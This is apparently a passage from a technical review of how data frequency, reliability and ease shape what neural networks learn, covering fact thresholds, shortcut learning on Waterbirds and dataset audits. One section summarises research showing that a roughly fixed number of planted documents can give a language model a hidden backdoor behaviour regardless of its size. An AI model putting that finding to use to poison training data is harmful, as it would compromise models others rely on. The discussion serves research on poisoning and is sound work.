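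Training-data counts can be estimated, to some extent, from a model's linear maps. A statistical model fitted to OLMo's linear maps estimated how often the objects occurred in GPT-J's training text to within a factor of ten 65 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for always guessing the average frequency. The statistical model was much less successful at estimating co-occurrence counts.

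All of this evidence is correlational. Frequent relations may also be simpler, or writers may express them in more varied sentences, and either could help a model form a linear map.

### Changing the text and training again

To test cause and effect, researchers have to change the training data. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took a saved checkpoint of OLMo 2, altered the next stretch of its training text, and resumed training. They kept everything else the same as in the original run, including the order of the remaining documents. They used the 1B and 7B models and concentrated on early training, when the models learn most of the tested facts.

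For each stretch, they selected facts that the model first got right at the end of it and continued to get right later. They then replaced every document in the stretch that contained both the subject and the object of such a fact, 0.5 to 4.7 per cent of documents. Accuracy on these facts fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the score from always giving the relation's most common answer. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed. When they replaced every document that mentioned *either* term, the models stopped learning the facts altogether, but this replaced 17 to 44 per cent of the text and so removed much besides the facts.

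They also moved documents that contained both terms from the next stretch into the current one. The models learned more of the facts early, though not all of them.

These experiments establish that co-occurrences cause some of the learning, but they also show why a co-occurrence count can't explain all of it. The model may have learned part of a fact from earlier text, or combined several documents that each contain part of it. Many matching documents don't state the fact. A page about a football match in Paris, for example, may mention France without saying that Paris is its capital. Nadkarni and colleagues checked the matching documents and found that only a fraction contained enough information to answer the question.

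The same method worked for exam-style science questions, which often contain no pair of names to search for. For each question, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the 1,000 documents that a standard search formula ranked as the best matches for the question and its answer. On questions from one science test that OLMo 2 7B had just learned, accuracy fell from 80.6 to 50.6 per cent, which was still about twice a simple baseline's 25 per cent.

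The interventions removed or added documents in bulk rather than varying the count of each fact step by step, so they don't establish a threshold. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) comes closer to establishing one. It inserted invented facts, which no earlier text could contain, into the pretraining data of 360-million-parameter models at different rates. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The paper notes that studies of natural text find much slower learning, and suggests that they overcount exposures by including texts that mention an entity without stating the fact.

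This curve has no obvious threshold. It shows that a few hundred clear statements can be enough for a small model to store a fact, although thousands were not enough in another experiment.

### Biographies mixed into web text

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) generated short biographies of invented people and mixed them into ordinary web text. Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, all chosen at random. The order and wording of the sentences change each time the biography appears. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the sentence correctly.

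Researchers trained 70-million-parameter models on 32 billion tokens that included 320,000 biographies. They varied the *mixing ratio*, the share of the training text made up of biographies.

| Mixing ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4% |
| 0.15 | 0.4% |
| 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

Random guessing achieves 0.44 per cent, so at ratios up to 0.2 the models had learned essentially nothing about these people. Accuracy rose more abruptly in models of 410 million parameters trained on four times as many biographies, from near zero at a ratio of 0.3 to about 80 per cent at 0.4.

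These ratios cover the biographies of 320,000 people, so any one biography appears only about six times per billion tokens at a ratio of 0.2, and about 14 times at 0.45.

A low ratio might slow learning rather than prevent it. Chan and colleagues' experiments with country comparisons suggested a critical density of task data but couldn't rule out slower learning. Gu and colleagues tested this possibility by training the 70M model at a ratio of 0.2 on 512 billion tokens, 16 times the original amount. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy was still close to zero. In the shorter run at a ratio of 0.45, the model learned more than half of the facts, although each biography appeared only about 450 times.

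As the ratio *r* fell from 0.8 to about 0.4, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy on the biographies grew in proportion to 1/*r*, as expected if each biography needed a fixed number of exposures. Below 0.4, the time grew much faster. At 0.25, reaching 40 per cent accuracy took more than 2.9 times as long as predicted by a power law fitted to the higher ratios, and more than twice as long as predicted by an exponential curve. An even longer run at 0.2 might eventually have succeeded, but no evidence suggests it would have been practical.

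Lack of space can't explain the failure either. One person's five attributes contain about 46 bits, so 320,000 biographies contain about 15 million bits, not counting the names. Gu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 70M model could store about 140 million bits. At a ratio of 0.8, a model of this size learned 87 per cent of the facts.

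The pattern also extends to simple procedures. The researchers took OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. They then mixed the collection into web text at different ratios. Accuracy on new slope problems again stayed low and then rose sharply, both as the ratio increased and as the models got larger. Memorising answers can't explain this, because a model trained at a ratio of 0.4 solved 60 per cent of the test problems after training on under 5 per cent of the 99 million possible problems. Results were similar for finding the largest of 30 numbers.

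### Why a model with room to spare may store nothing

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold as a *knapsack problem*, in which someone packing a knapsack of limited size should choose the items with the most value for the space they take up. A model of limited capacity should likewise store whatever lowers its average loss most per unit of space. Web text always contains something else worth storing, so biographies compete with it for space even if the model has room for all of them.

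Suppose a model's capacity consists of equal blocks. The first block used for web text, which might hold the most common words and basic grammar, lowers the loss on web text by 100 units. The second lowers it by 50, the third by 33, and the *k*th by 100/*k*, because the model stores the most useful patterns first. All the biographies fit into three blocks. Each of these lowers the loss on biographies by the same amount, 140 units, because everyone in the dataset appears equally often.

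If biographies make up 10 per cent of the text, a block of biographies lowers the average loss by 0.1 × 140 = 14 units, and the first block of web text lowers it by 0.9 × 100 = 90.

| | Web block 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Each biography block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% biographies | 90 | 45 | 30 | 22.5 | 18 | 15 | 12.9 | 14 |
| 20% biographies | 80 | 40 | 26.7 | 20 | 16 | 13.3 | 11.4 | 28 |

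At 10 per cent, the first six blocks of web text are each worth more than 14 units, so a model with six blocks stores no biographies. In a larger model, the seventh, eighth and ninth blocks should all go to biographies, because another block of web text is worth only 12.9 units. A model with nine blocks therefore stores every biography, with only 50 per cent more capacity than the model that stores none.

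If biographies make up 20 per cent of the six-block model's training mixture, a block of them is worth 28 units, more than the third block of web text. The model should then store two blocks of web text, all three blocks of biographies, and one more block of web text, in that order. Doubling the biographies' share has again taken a model of the same size from storing none of them to storing all of them.

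Training for longer on the same mixture doesn't change any number in the table, so thousands of extra exposures may not help. The table also shows why larger models have lower thresholds. A larger model has already stored the most useful patterns in web text, so storing more web text helps it less, and a rarer fact can be just as useful to store.

The general version uses the fact that loss on web text falls with capacity *M* roughly as C + A/M<sup>α</sup>, where C, A and α are constants. One more unit of capacity then lowers this loss by αA/M<sup>α+1</sup>, and web text makes up 1 − r of the data. Storing a fact that takes *h* bits saves *h* bits of loss each time the fact comes up. If it comes up in a share *p* of the biography data, each stored bit saves rp bits of average loss. Storing facts becomes worthwhile when

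rp > (1 − r) × αA/M<sup>α+1</sup>.

The product *rp* is the fact's frequency in the whole mixture. For small *r*, the threshold frequency at which a fact becomes worth storing is therefore proportional to 1/M<sup>α+1</sup>. Because the exponent is greater than 1, doubling a model's capacity more than halves this threshold.

The knapsack argument assumes a learner that always finds the best use of its capacity, which real training does not guarantee. Forgetting is another possible cause of thresholds. At a ratio of 0.2, a given biography comes up about once every 150 training steps, and updates from other text may erase most of what the model learned from it in between. Chang and colleagues proposed something similar in 2024, after inserting new facts into training and measuring how the models forgot them. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that has better uses for its parameters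 will tend to overwrite a rare fact. But the knapsack argument makes a testable prediction about how fast the threshold should fall as models grow.

### Larger models and rarer facts

Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 synthetic biographies into 100 groups, ordered from common to rare, which together made up only 1 per cent of the training text. For each model size, they found the first group on which accuracy fell below 80 per cent. The frequency of that group fell with model size as a power law with exponent 1.15. The loss on their web text gave α ≈ 0.28, so the theory predicts an exponent of 1.28, which is reasonably close, especially for a simplified theory. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

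The researchers found a similar trend in published models. They measured the popularity of real entities by Wikipedia page views. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, the popularity above which a model reached 60 per cent accuracy on questions about these entities generally fell as models got larger. But the relationship is loose. When the researchers used it to estimate GPT-4's size from its answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

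*Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian language models, each trained on roughly 130 billion tokens. On a quiz of factual questions, the 1.5B model scored 51.6 per cent, the 3.2B model 61.4 per cent and the 6B model 65.0 per cent. The differences between sizes were much larger than the gains from training any one model further after an initial period. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, saw 791 tokens per parameter, compared with 22 for the largest, but the additional text per parameter did not make up for its small size.

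In the references that Smith and colleagues collected, larger models likewise recalled more obscure papers. The median correct reference from Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B base model. They summarised the joint effect of size and frequency in a formula fitted to 16 models:

quality = σ(1.48 log P + 0.46 log S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, the logarithms are base 10, and σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. P and S together explain 60 per cent of the variation in quality. By this formula, a topic with a tenth as many works needs a model about twice as large to reach the same quality. But Gu and colleagues' exponent implies that a fact a tenth as common needs a model about seven times as large.

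The results probably differ because the two studies count different things. A topic with ten times as many papers mostly has more papers to know about, and each one is cited only modestly more often. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that S mixes the number of papers with how often each is cited. Their study is also observational, and they had no access to any of the models' training corpora. One of them co-founded the company whose software graded the references, but the others compared its grades with those of human judges, and the two agreed in 94 per cent of cases.

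Even so, the formula gives a rough estimate of the model size needed for rare topics. Raising the score for school dropout prevention in rural areas to 0.90 by size alone would take tens of trillions of parameters. A developer would do better to let the model look such references up.

### Sharing space inside the network

The knapsack argument treats capacity as a quantity of stored information. Research on *superposition* describes a related competition for the dimensions of a network's internal activity. A layer whose activity consists of 1,000 numbers could give 1,000 features a dimension each, but it can represent many more if their directions overlap slightly. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, which is called interference. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks in 2022, and *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea to earlier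 work on word representations. It also finds that the representation adapts to features of unequal frequency, which lowers the loss. In one simplified network that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews, the most important features get a dimension of their own, some less important ones get part of one, and the rest get none. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) treats a feature's importance as its value for reducing loss, which depends on how frequent, predictive and relevant it is.

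Smith and colleagues propose a mechanism for the long tail in which a fact's signal gets stronger with its frequency and larger networks have less interference, so rare facts become readable only once the interference is low enough. They present this as a motivation for their formula rather than a derivation. The parallel with the knapsack argument is also inexact, because the number of dimensions in a layer doesn't determine how much information the whole network can store.

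### Making rare facts worth storing

If the threshold depends on how often each fact appears, a developer can raise that frequency without increasing the dataset's share of the training text. Gu and colleagues' simplest method is to discard part of the dataset so that the remaining facts appear more often.

They tried this with a 410M model and a ratio of 0.2, where the model had learned nothing from the full set of 1.28 million biographies. When trained on half of the biographies, it learned 37.5 per cent of the facts in them. With 56 per cent of the biographies, it learned 39.8 per cent, equivalent to about 287,000 complete biographies. With 62.5 per cent, accuracy fell to 1.2 per cent. The best result therefore came just below the share at which learning failed, which a developer would have to find by experiment. Average performance on five general tests was about one percentage point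 below that of a model trained without biographies.

The other method is to restate the facts more briefly, so that each takes fewer tokens and can appear more often. Gu and colleagues condensed the name, birth date and occupation of each of 275,000 real people from Wikipedia into one short line. They added these lines to the original texts and kept the overall share of biographical material at 10 per cent. When the short lines contained 10 per cent as many tokens as the original texts, a 410M model learned about four times as many facts as it did without them. At 30 per cent, it learned about 20 times as many.

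Subsampling leaves out some facts so that the model can learn others, and condensing helps only with the details that someone chose to keep. A developer using either method has to decide in advance which rare facts matter.

Later training can also teach a model facts, but how well it works depends on how often the entity appeared in earlier text. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued the pretraining of several models on documents with updated facts. An entity's frequency in the original pretraining data was the strongest predictor of whether a model ever acquired the new facts about it. Models learned some facts about common entities but often forgot them later, and they learned little or nothing about rare ones. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found a similar dependence across languages. After further training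 in Persian, a mainly English model was more likely to answer Persian questions about entities that had been common in its English text, even if they had never appeared in its Persian text.

### Number of documents or share of the data

Gu and colleagues' results suggest that a fact's share of the training text matters more than the number of times it appears. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) seems to show the opposite. The researchers studied whether an attacker could give a model a hidden behaviour by planting documents in its training data. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and increased the amount of ordinary text in proportion to model size, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much of it as the smallest. About the same number of planted documents was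 enough at every size, even though they made up a much smaller share of the largest models' training text.

Part of the conflict may come from comparing models of different sizes. Gu and colleagues' exponent implies that the threshold share falls slightly faster than model size grows. In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, the amount of text grew in proportion to model size, so the number of documents needed to reach the threshold would stay almost constant, falling by a factor of only about 1.6 while the model became 22 times as large. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might offset the dilution of those examples in more text.

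This can't be the whole explanation, because the number of planted documents was still the main predictor of success when they varied the amount of ordinary text at a fixed model size, and when they varied the share of planted documents directly. They did the first with half and double the usual amount of text for the two smallest models, and the second in further experiments with a 6.9B model. The study of linear maps also supports a threshold based on counts rather than shares. A relation that reached 2,000 co-occurrences after 41 billion tokens had almost 50 times the share of one that took 2 trillion tokens to reach that count, yet the same threshold applied to both.

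These results may be compatible if counts matter well above the threshold and shares matter near it. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, training time was proportional to 1/*r* at high ratios, so the number of exposures needed was constant, as in Souly and colleagues' results. At lower ratios, extra exposures no longer made up for a lower share. A planted behaviour may be far above its threshold even when its documents are a tiny part of the data, because they all teach the same association, which takes little capacity to store. The 320,000 biographies, by contrast, contain 1.6 million separate facts, and each fact helps only when that person comes up.

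This is conjecture, and neither paper tests it. One could test it by planting many unrelated associations at once, keeping the number of documents for each one fixed, and adding increasing amounts of ordinary text. If the conjecture is right, dilution should make little difference at first and then abruptly stop the model from learning the associations. It would also mean that a fixed number of documents might be enough to teach a model one simple rule, but a large body of rare facts would need a minimum share of the training text.

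## Why image classifiers prefer easy features to reliable ones

A model can ignore a variable that appears in every training example. In Waterbirds, an image dataset that researchers often use to study shortcuts, every picture contains a bird, and the kind of bird always determines the right answer. Networks trained on these pictures still rely heavily on the background. This supports the rival view that frequency matters less than how reliable a variable is and how easily a network can extract it.

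### Birds and backgrounds

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training images, 95 per cent of waterbirds appear against an ocean or lake and 95 per cent of landbirds against a forest.

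| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |

The four sizes come from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), which assigns them to the wrong groups. Sagawa and colleagues state that the 56 images show waterbirds on land.

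Sagawa and colleagues started from ResNet-50, a standard image network that had already learned to classify ordinary photographs. After one pass through the Waterbirds training images, it classified 93.8 per cent of new images correctly on average but only 6.7 per cent of those in its worst group, much as if it had looked only at the background. After 300 passes, it classified every training image correctly, and its accuracy on new images was 97.3 per cent on average and 60.0 per cent in the worst group. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) repeated the standard training and reported accuracy of 96.5 per cent for waterbirds on water and 72.9 per cent for waterbirds on land. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so getting every waterbird on land wrong would lower it by only 1.2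 points.

In Waterbirds, the bird appears as often as the background and predicts the label more reliably. The two point to different labels in only 240 of the 4,795 images, so the background predicts the label correctly about 95% of the time. Because this predictivity is itself a kind of frequency, Waterbirds alone can't show that frequency is unimportant.

A 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, described in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), isolates the effect of ease better. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, always pairing 0 with a car and 1 with a truck. Both halves were present in every image and indicated the answer perfectly, but every network relied entirely on the digit. Replacing the photograph didn't change the output, and neither larger networks nor several standard remedies helped.

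### Varying predictivity and availability separately

Hermann and colleagues built artificial data in which they could set each variable's predictivity and availability independently. Every example has a label *y*, either +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the *core* variable that a good classifier should mostly use. Each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +μ when the label is +1 and on −μ when it is −1. Predictivity is the probability that the number's sign matches the label:

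ρ = P(sign(z) = y) = Φ(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90 per cent, and 1.04 gives 85 per cent.

The network doesn't see the two numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α<sub>s</sub>z<sub>s</sub>w<sub>s</sub> + α<sub>c</sub>z<sub>c</sub>w<sub>c</sub>,

in which the subscripts stand for shortcut and core, and each *w* is a random direction. Raising α<sub>s</sub> makes the shortcut account for more of the variation in the input without making it a better guide to the label. This is the main way the researchers changed availability. They also tried passing a variable through random nonlinear layers, which makes it harder to extract.

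Some reliance on the shortcut is sensible because it carries information. The researchers therefore calculated how much a statistically optimal classifier would rely on it, and defined *shortcut bias* as a network's reliance beyond that amount.

In the experiments, the core variable was always right 90 per cent of the time. When the shortcut was equally predictive, networks preferred whichever variable was more available. If the shortcut was available enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. With a shortcut that was 64 times as strong in the input and right 85 per cent of the time, the bias towards the shortcut increased with the number of layers. Linear networks, whose output is just a weighted sum of the inputs, had little bias.

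An image network trained on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where the colours carried the information, also relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when it was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a picture than the object does, which may partly explain why classifiers rely on them.

On Waterbirds, the researchers kept the bird's predictivity at 99 per cent and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where the two conflicted fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. The researchers infer from this over-reliance that the background is more available, so using availability to explain the over-reliance would be circular. But they also enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background, or removed its colour. These changes raised accuracy on conflicting images without changing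 how often bird and background agreed, which is good causal evidence that ease matters separately from frequency.

### Why a linear network has no availability bias

Hermann and colleagues' theory uses the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. For very wide networks, the kernel splits learning into separate patterns of output, called eigenfunctions. Each has an eigenvalue that sets how quickly the network learns it.

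For these data, a linear network can learn only one pattern, which runs along the line between the centres of the two classes. Making one variable slightly more available therefore changes nothing about the learned function except possibly its overall size. A network with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero, has two patterns, one straight and one curved. Its output mixes them in proportions that depend on availability.

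In the resulting formula, a ReLU network is more sensitive to variable 1 than to variable 2 if

a<sub>1</sub>μ<sub>1</sub> > a<sub>2</sub>μ<sub>2</sub>,

where *a* is availability and μ increases with predictivity. Suppose the core variable is right 90 per cent of the time and the shortcut 85 per cent. The network favours the shortcut once it is about 1.24 times as available (1.28/1.04). A shortcut that is right only 60 per cent of the time would need to be about five times as available.

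These figures illustrate a trade-off and shouldn't be used as forecasts. The proof assumes a very wide two-layer network and little variation within each class, and it replaces the exact kernel with an approximation. The difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) arrives at a similar trade-off for the start of training. In its simplified model, the network learns the shortcut faster than the core variable if

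β<sub>s</sub>(2α − 1) > β<sub>c</sub>,

where β reflects how easy each variable is and α is now the share of examples in which the shortcut gives the right answer. If α is 95 per cent, as in Waterbirds, the shortcut has to be only 1.11 times as easy as the core variable. If α is 75 per cent it has to be twice as easy, and at 50 per cent no amount of ease is enough. Adding distinguishing cases can therefore offset an easy shortcut.

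### Frequency as a source of ease

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) identifies shortcuts with the patterns that a network learns fastest, which are those with the largest eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The paper also shows that frequency affects these eigenvalues, so availability and frequency are not entirely separate explanations.

Their analysis covers a linear network trained on data that form clusters, such as waterbirds on water. If the cluster centres lie in perpendicular directions, the eigenvalue for a cluster's direction is

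λ = σ² + πd²,

where π is the cluster's share of the examples, *d* is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the average variance within clusters. The remaining error in that direction shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to λ.

In a dataset of four clusters, all with *d* = 1 and σ² = 0.1, two clusters contain 45 per cent of the examples each and two contain 5 per cent each. The eigenvalues are 0.55 for the common clusters and 0.15 for the rare ones, so the network learns the common directions 3.7 times as fast. It also gives them more weight at the end of training. The final weight is πd/(σ² + πd²), which is 0.82 for a common cluster and 0.33 for a rare one. If there were no variation within clusters, both weights would be 1 and frequency would affect only the speed of learning.

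So even a linear network favours common patterns when examples vary within each cluster. This is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the strength of a variable in the input and assumes very little variation. Lim and colleagues consider that assumption risky for real images. In their experiments with nonlinear networks, the patterns learned fastest in Waterbirds responded to the background.

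*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on how models change during training, raises a stronger possibility. The apparent preference for simple patterns might be a preference for frequent ones, if simple patterns are common in nature or in datasets. This could be true even in the experiment with digits and vehicles, although every image contained both. Handwritten 0s look much alike, while photographs of cars vary in angle, colour and setting, so the visible patterns that make up a 0 may recur much more often than those that make up a car.

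A network that learns a shortcut quickly may not rely on it permanently. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) trained a network on images of digits whose colour was a shortcut. The network learned colour rapidly, and shape became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images strengthened the shortcut, while smaller training batches weakened it.

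The total amount of data may matter too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues treat learning as compression in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026). The best model minimises the bits needed to describe its rule plus the bits needed to correct the rule's errors. A background rule that is right 95 per cent of the time needs about 0.29 bits of correction per image. If a perfect bird rule took 10,000 more bits to describe, it would be worth learning only with more than about 35,000 images. If the background were right 99 per cent of the time, the threshold would be about 124,000. In Gu and colleagues' knapsack argument, by contrast, more data of the same mixture made no difference, because the model's capacity was the limit. Marty and colleagues also predict that more data can sometimes do harm, by making complex but unreliable cues worth learning.

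### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background might not have learned to recognise the bird at all. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that varied in how often the bird matched the background. They then tested each network on the usual pictures and on birds against plain grey.

| Training images in which bird and background agree | Worst-group accuracy, usual pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
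|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The network that had never seen a distinguishing case recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as the one trained on balanced data. The rarity of such cases seems to have affected how much weight the network gave to the bird, but hardly affected its ability to recognise one. However, these networks had already been trained on ordinary photographs, so much of this ability may have come from that earlier training.

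The researchers therefore trained other networks from scratch on images that joined an easy digit to something harder. When the digit agreed with the label in 95 or 99 per cent of the training images, a probe could recover the harder variable almost as well as possible, so even 1 per cent of distinguishing cases was enough for the networks to represent it. When the digit agreed every time, accuracy on conflicting images was zero. The probe could still recover the harder variable if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but much less well if it was a car or truck. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this limit. In its simplified setting, the shortcut competes with the core variable and suppresses it when the shortcut's correlation with the label is at its maximum.

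If a network represents the bird but gives it too little weight, changing the weights should be enough to correct this. The last layer of an image classifier computes a weighted sum of the features extracted by the earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers fixed and trained a new last layer on held-out images with equal numbers from all four groups. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent.

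Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, examined why last-layer retraining helps even when the held-out images are not fully balanced. Their evidence suggests the main reason is that groups are better balanced in the held-out images than in the training images. They had expected the explanation to lie in the geometry of the network's features.

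Some shortcuts depend on layers before the last, so retraining only the last layer corrects them only partly. When shape and texture conflicted, one network trained on ordinary photographs classified images by shape in 21.4 per cent of cases. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0 per cent, while training the entire network on those images raised it to 81.4 per cent.

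Le and colleagues found a similar limit in photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, but none of the cancerous ones did. Among lesions without a patch, retraining the last layer raised accuracy on cancerous ones from 64.4 to 85.8 per cent but lowered it on harmless ones from 94.3 to 77.7 per cent. Some of the features the new layer used responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, so no choice of last-layer weights could separate the two within such a feature.

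The retrained network was also more accurate on images with a patch than on those without, for both kinds of lesion. A network that ignored patches shouldn't show this difference. The researchers had to paste patches into cancerous images to get examples with both, so the new layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

### Rebalancing and reweighting

A developer who knows which group each image belongs to can change how much each group counts during the main training. *Upweighting* draws every group equally often, which repeats the rare images many times. *Subsampling* discards images from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. *Group DRO*, which Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks, continually shifts weight towards the group with the highest loss.

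Researchers have compared these methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a shortcut to the answer "contradicts".

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | MultiNLI, worst group |
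|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Upweighting | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

The subsampling and last-layer figures come from Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison and the others from Sagawa and colleagues, so differences of a few points mean little. Last-layer retraining also uses held-out images for training, while the other methods use them only to choose settings.

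The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 images, so subsampling all four groups to that size leaves only 224, under 5 per cent of the data. Training on these images gave far better worst-group accuracy than standard training on all 4,795. In most of the discarded images, the background predicted the right label. Again, the networks started with features learned from ordinary photographs, and 224 images would probably not be enough to learn about birds from scratch.

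Reweighting can fail if a network memorises its training data, because once the loss on every image is close to zero, a larger weight changes it very little. With ordinary settings, group DRO left worst-group accuracy on CelebA at 41.1 per cent, the same as standard training. Group DRO helped only when Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early or added a strong penalty on large parameters, so that the network could no longer fit every image.

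Under that penalty, standard training fitted the common groups at the expense of the rare ones. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 35.7 per cent even on the training images and 21.3 per cent on new ones. Group DRO reached 97.5 and 84.6 per cent. This resembles the competition for capacity in the knapsack argument.

All of these methods require someone to identify the shortcut first, although the labels needn't be perfect. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues defined the groups by whether people wore lipstick, instead of by sex, and added four irrelevant attributes. Group DRO still reached 78.9 per cent accuracy in the worst-performing original group, compared with 86.7 per cent with the correct attribute and 37.8 per cent for standard training.

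### Reliability and frequency in a small language model

Predictivity and frequency are hard to separate in Waterbirds, but researchers can set them independently in artificial text. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) does this to study *induction heads*, small circuits that copy repeated patterns. If "Gracie Howell" appears in a text and "Gracie" comes up again later, an induction head raises the probability of "Howell".

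The researchers generated text from the word-pair statistics of real web pages and controlled two quantities. *Frequency* (F) is the share of positions at which a token that began an earlier pair comes up again. *Reliability* (R) is how often the same token then follows it. They trained 60 models of 50 million parameters, one for each combination of ten frequencies and six reliabilities, and measured how strongly the best head in each model attended to the token it should copy. A formula fitted to the results was

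strength = σ(4.30 × (0.472 ln F + 1.251 ln R + 2.32)).

The weight on reliability is more than twice the weight on frequency. An induction head formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the two values swapped, although 9 per cent of positions complete a repeated pair in both cases. Copying is a poor rule if it is wrong nine times out of ten, even when there are many chances to use it.

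Frequency still matters, since the formula implies that if F falls to a tenth, R has to be about 2.4 times as high to give the same strength. The boundary lies at a reliability of about 0.37 when the frequency is 0.1, and about 0.89 when it is 0.01. In separate experiments with fully artificial text, the shape of the word distribution mattered only near the boundary. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only if the text was Zipfian, each word affected the next, and words fell into categories.

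The two weights also apply to proportional changes, and frequency can vary by a much larger factor than reliability. Raising R from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 2.7 to the sum inside the formula, while a thousandfold rise in F would add 3.3. A thousandfold range is well beyond what the researchers tested, but country names in Chan and colleagues' small-model experiments differed 6,800-fold in frequency. Frequency could therefore account for more of the differences between variables in real text, even if the same proportional change in reliability matters more.

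### Auditing medical datasets for shortcuts

Developers can look for likely shortcuts before they train a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, an audit from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. For each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph, G-AUDIT calculates two scores that closely match predictivity and availability.

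*Utility* is the mutual information between the attribute and the diagnosis, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The audit adjusts it for chance and for the number of categories. *Detectability* is how well a separate network can predict the attribute from the image or text. An attribute needs both to be a dangerous shortcut, since a model can't use an attribute it can't detect.

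The researchers applied the audit to 25,331 skin-lesion images, where the task was to tell malignant from benign lesions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three riskiest attributes are unrelated to the patient and probably indicate which clinic or camera produced the image. A network could still detect them after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions.

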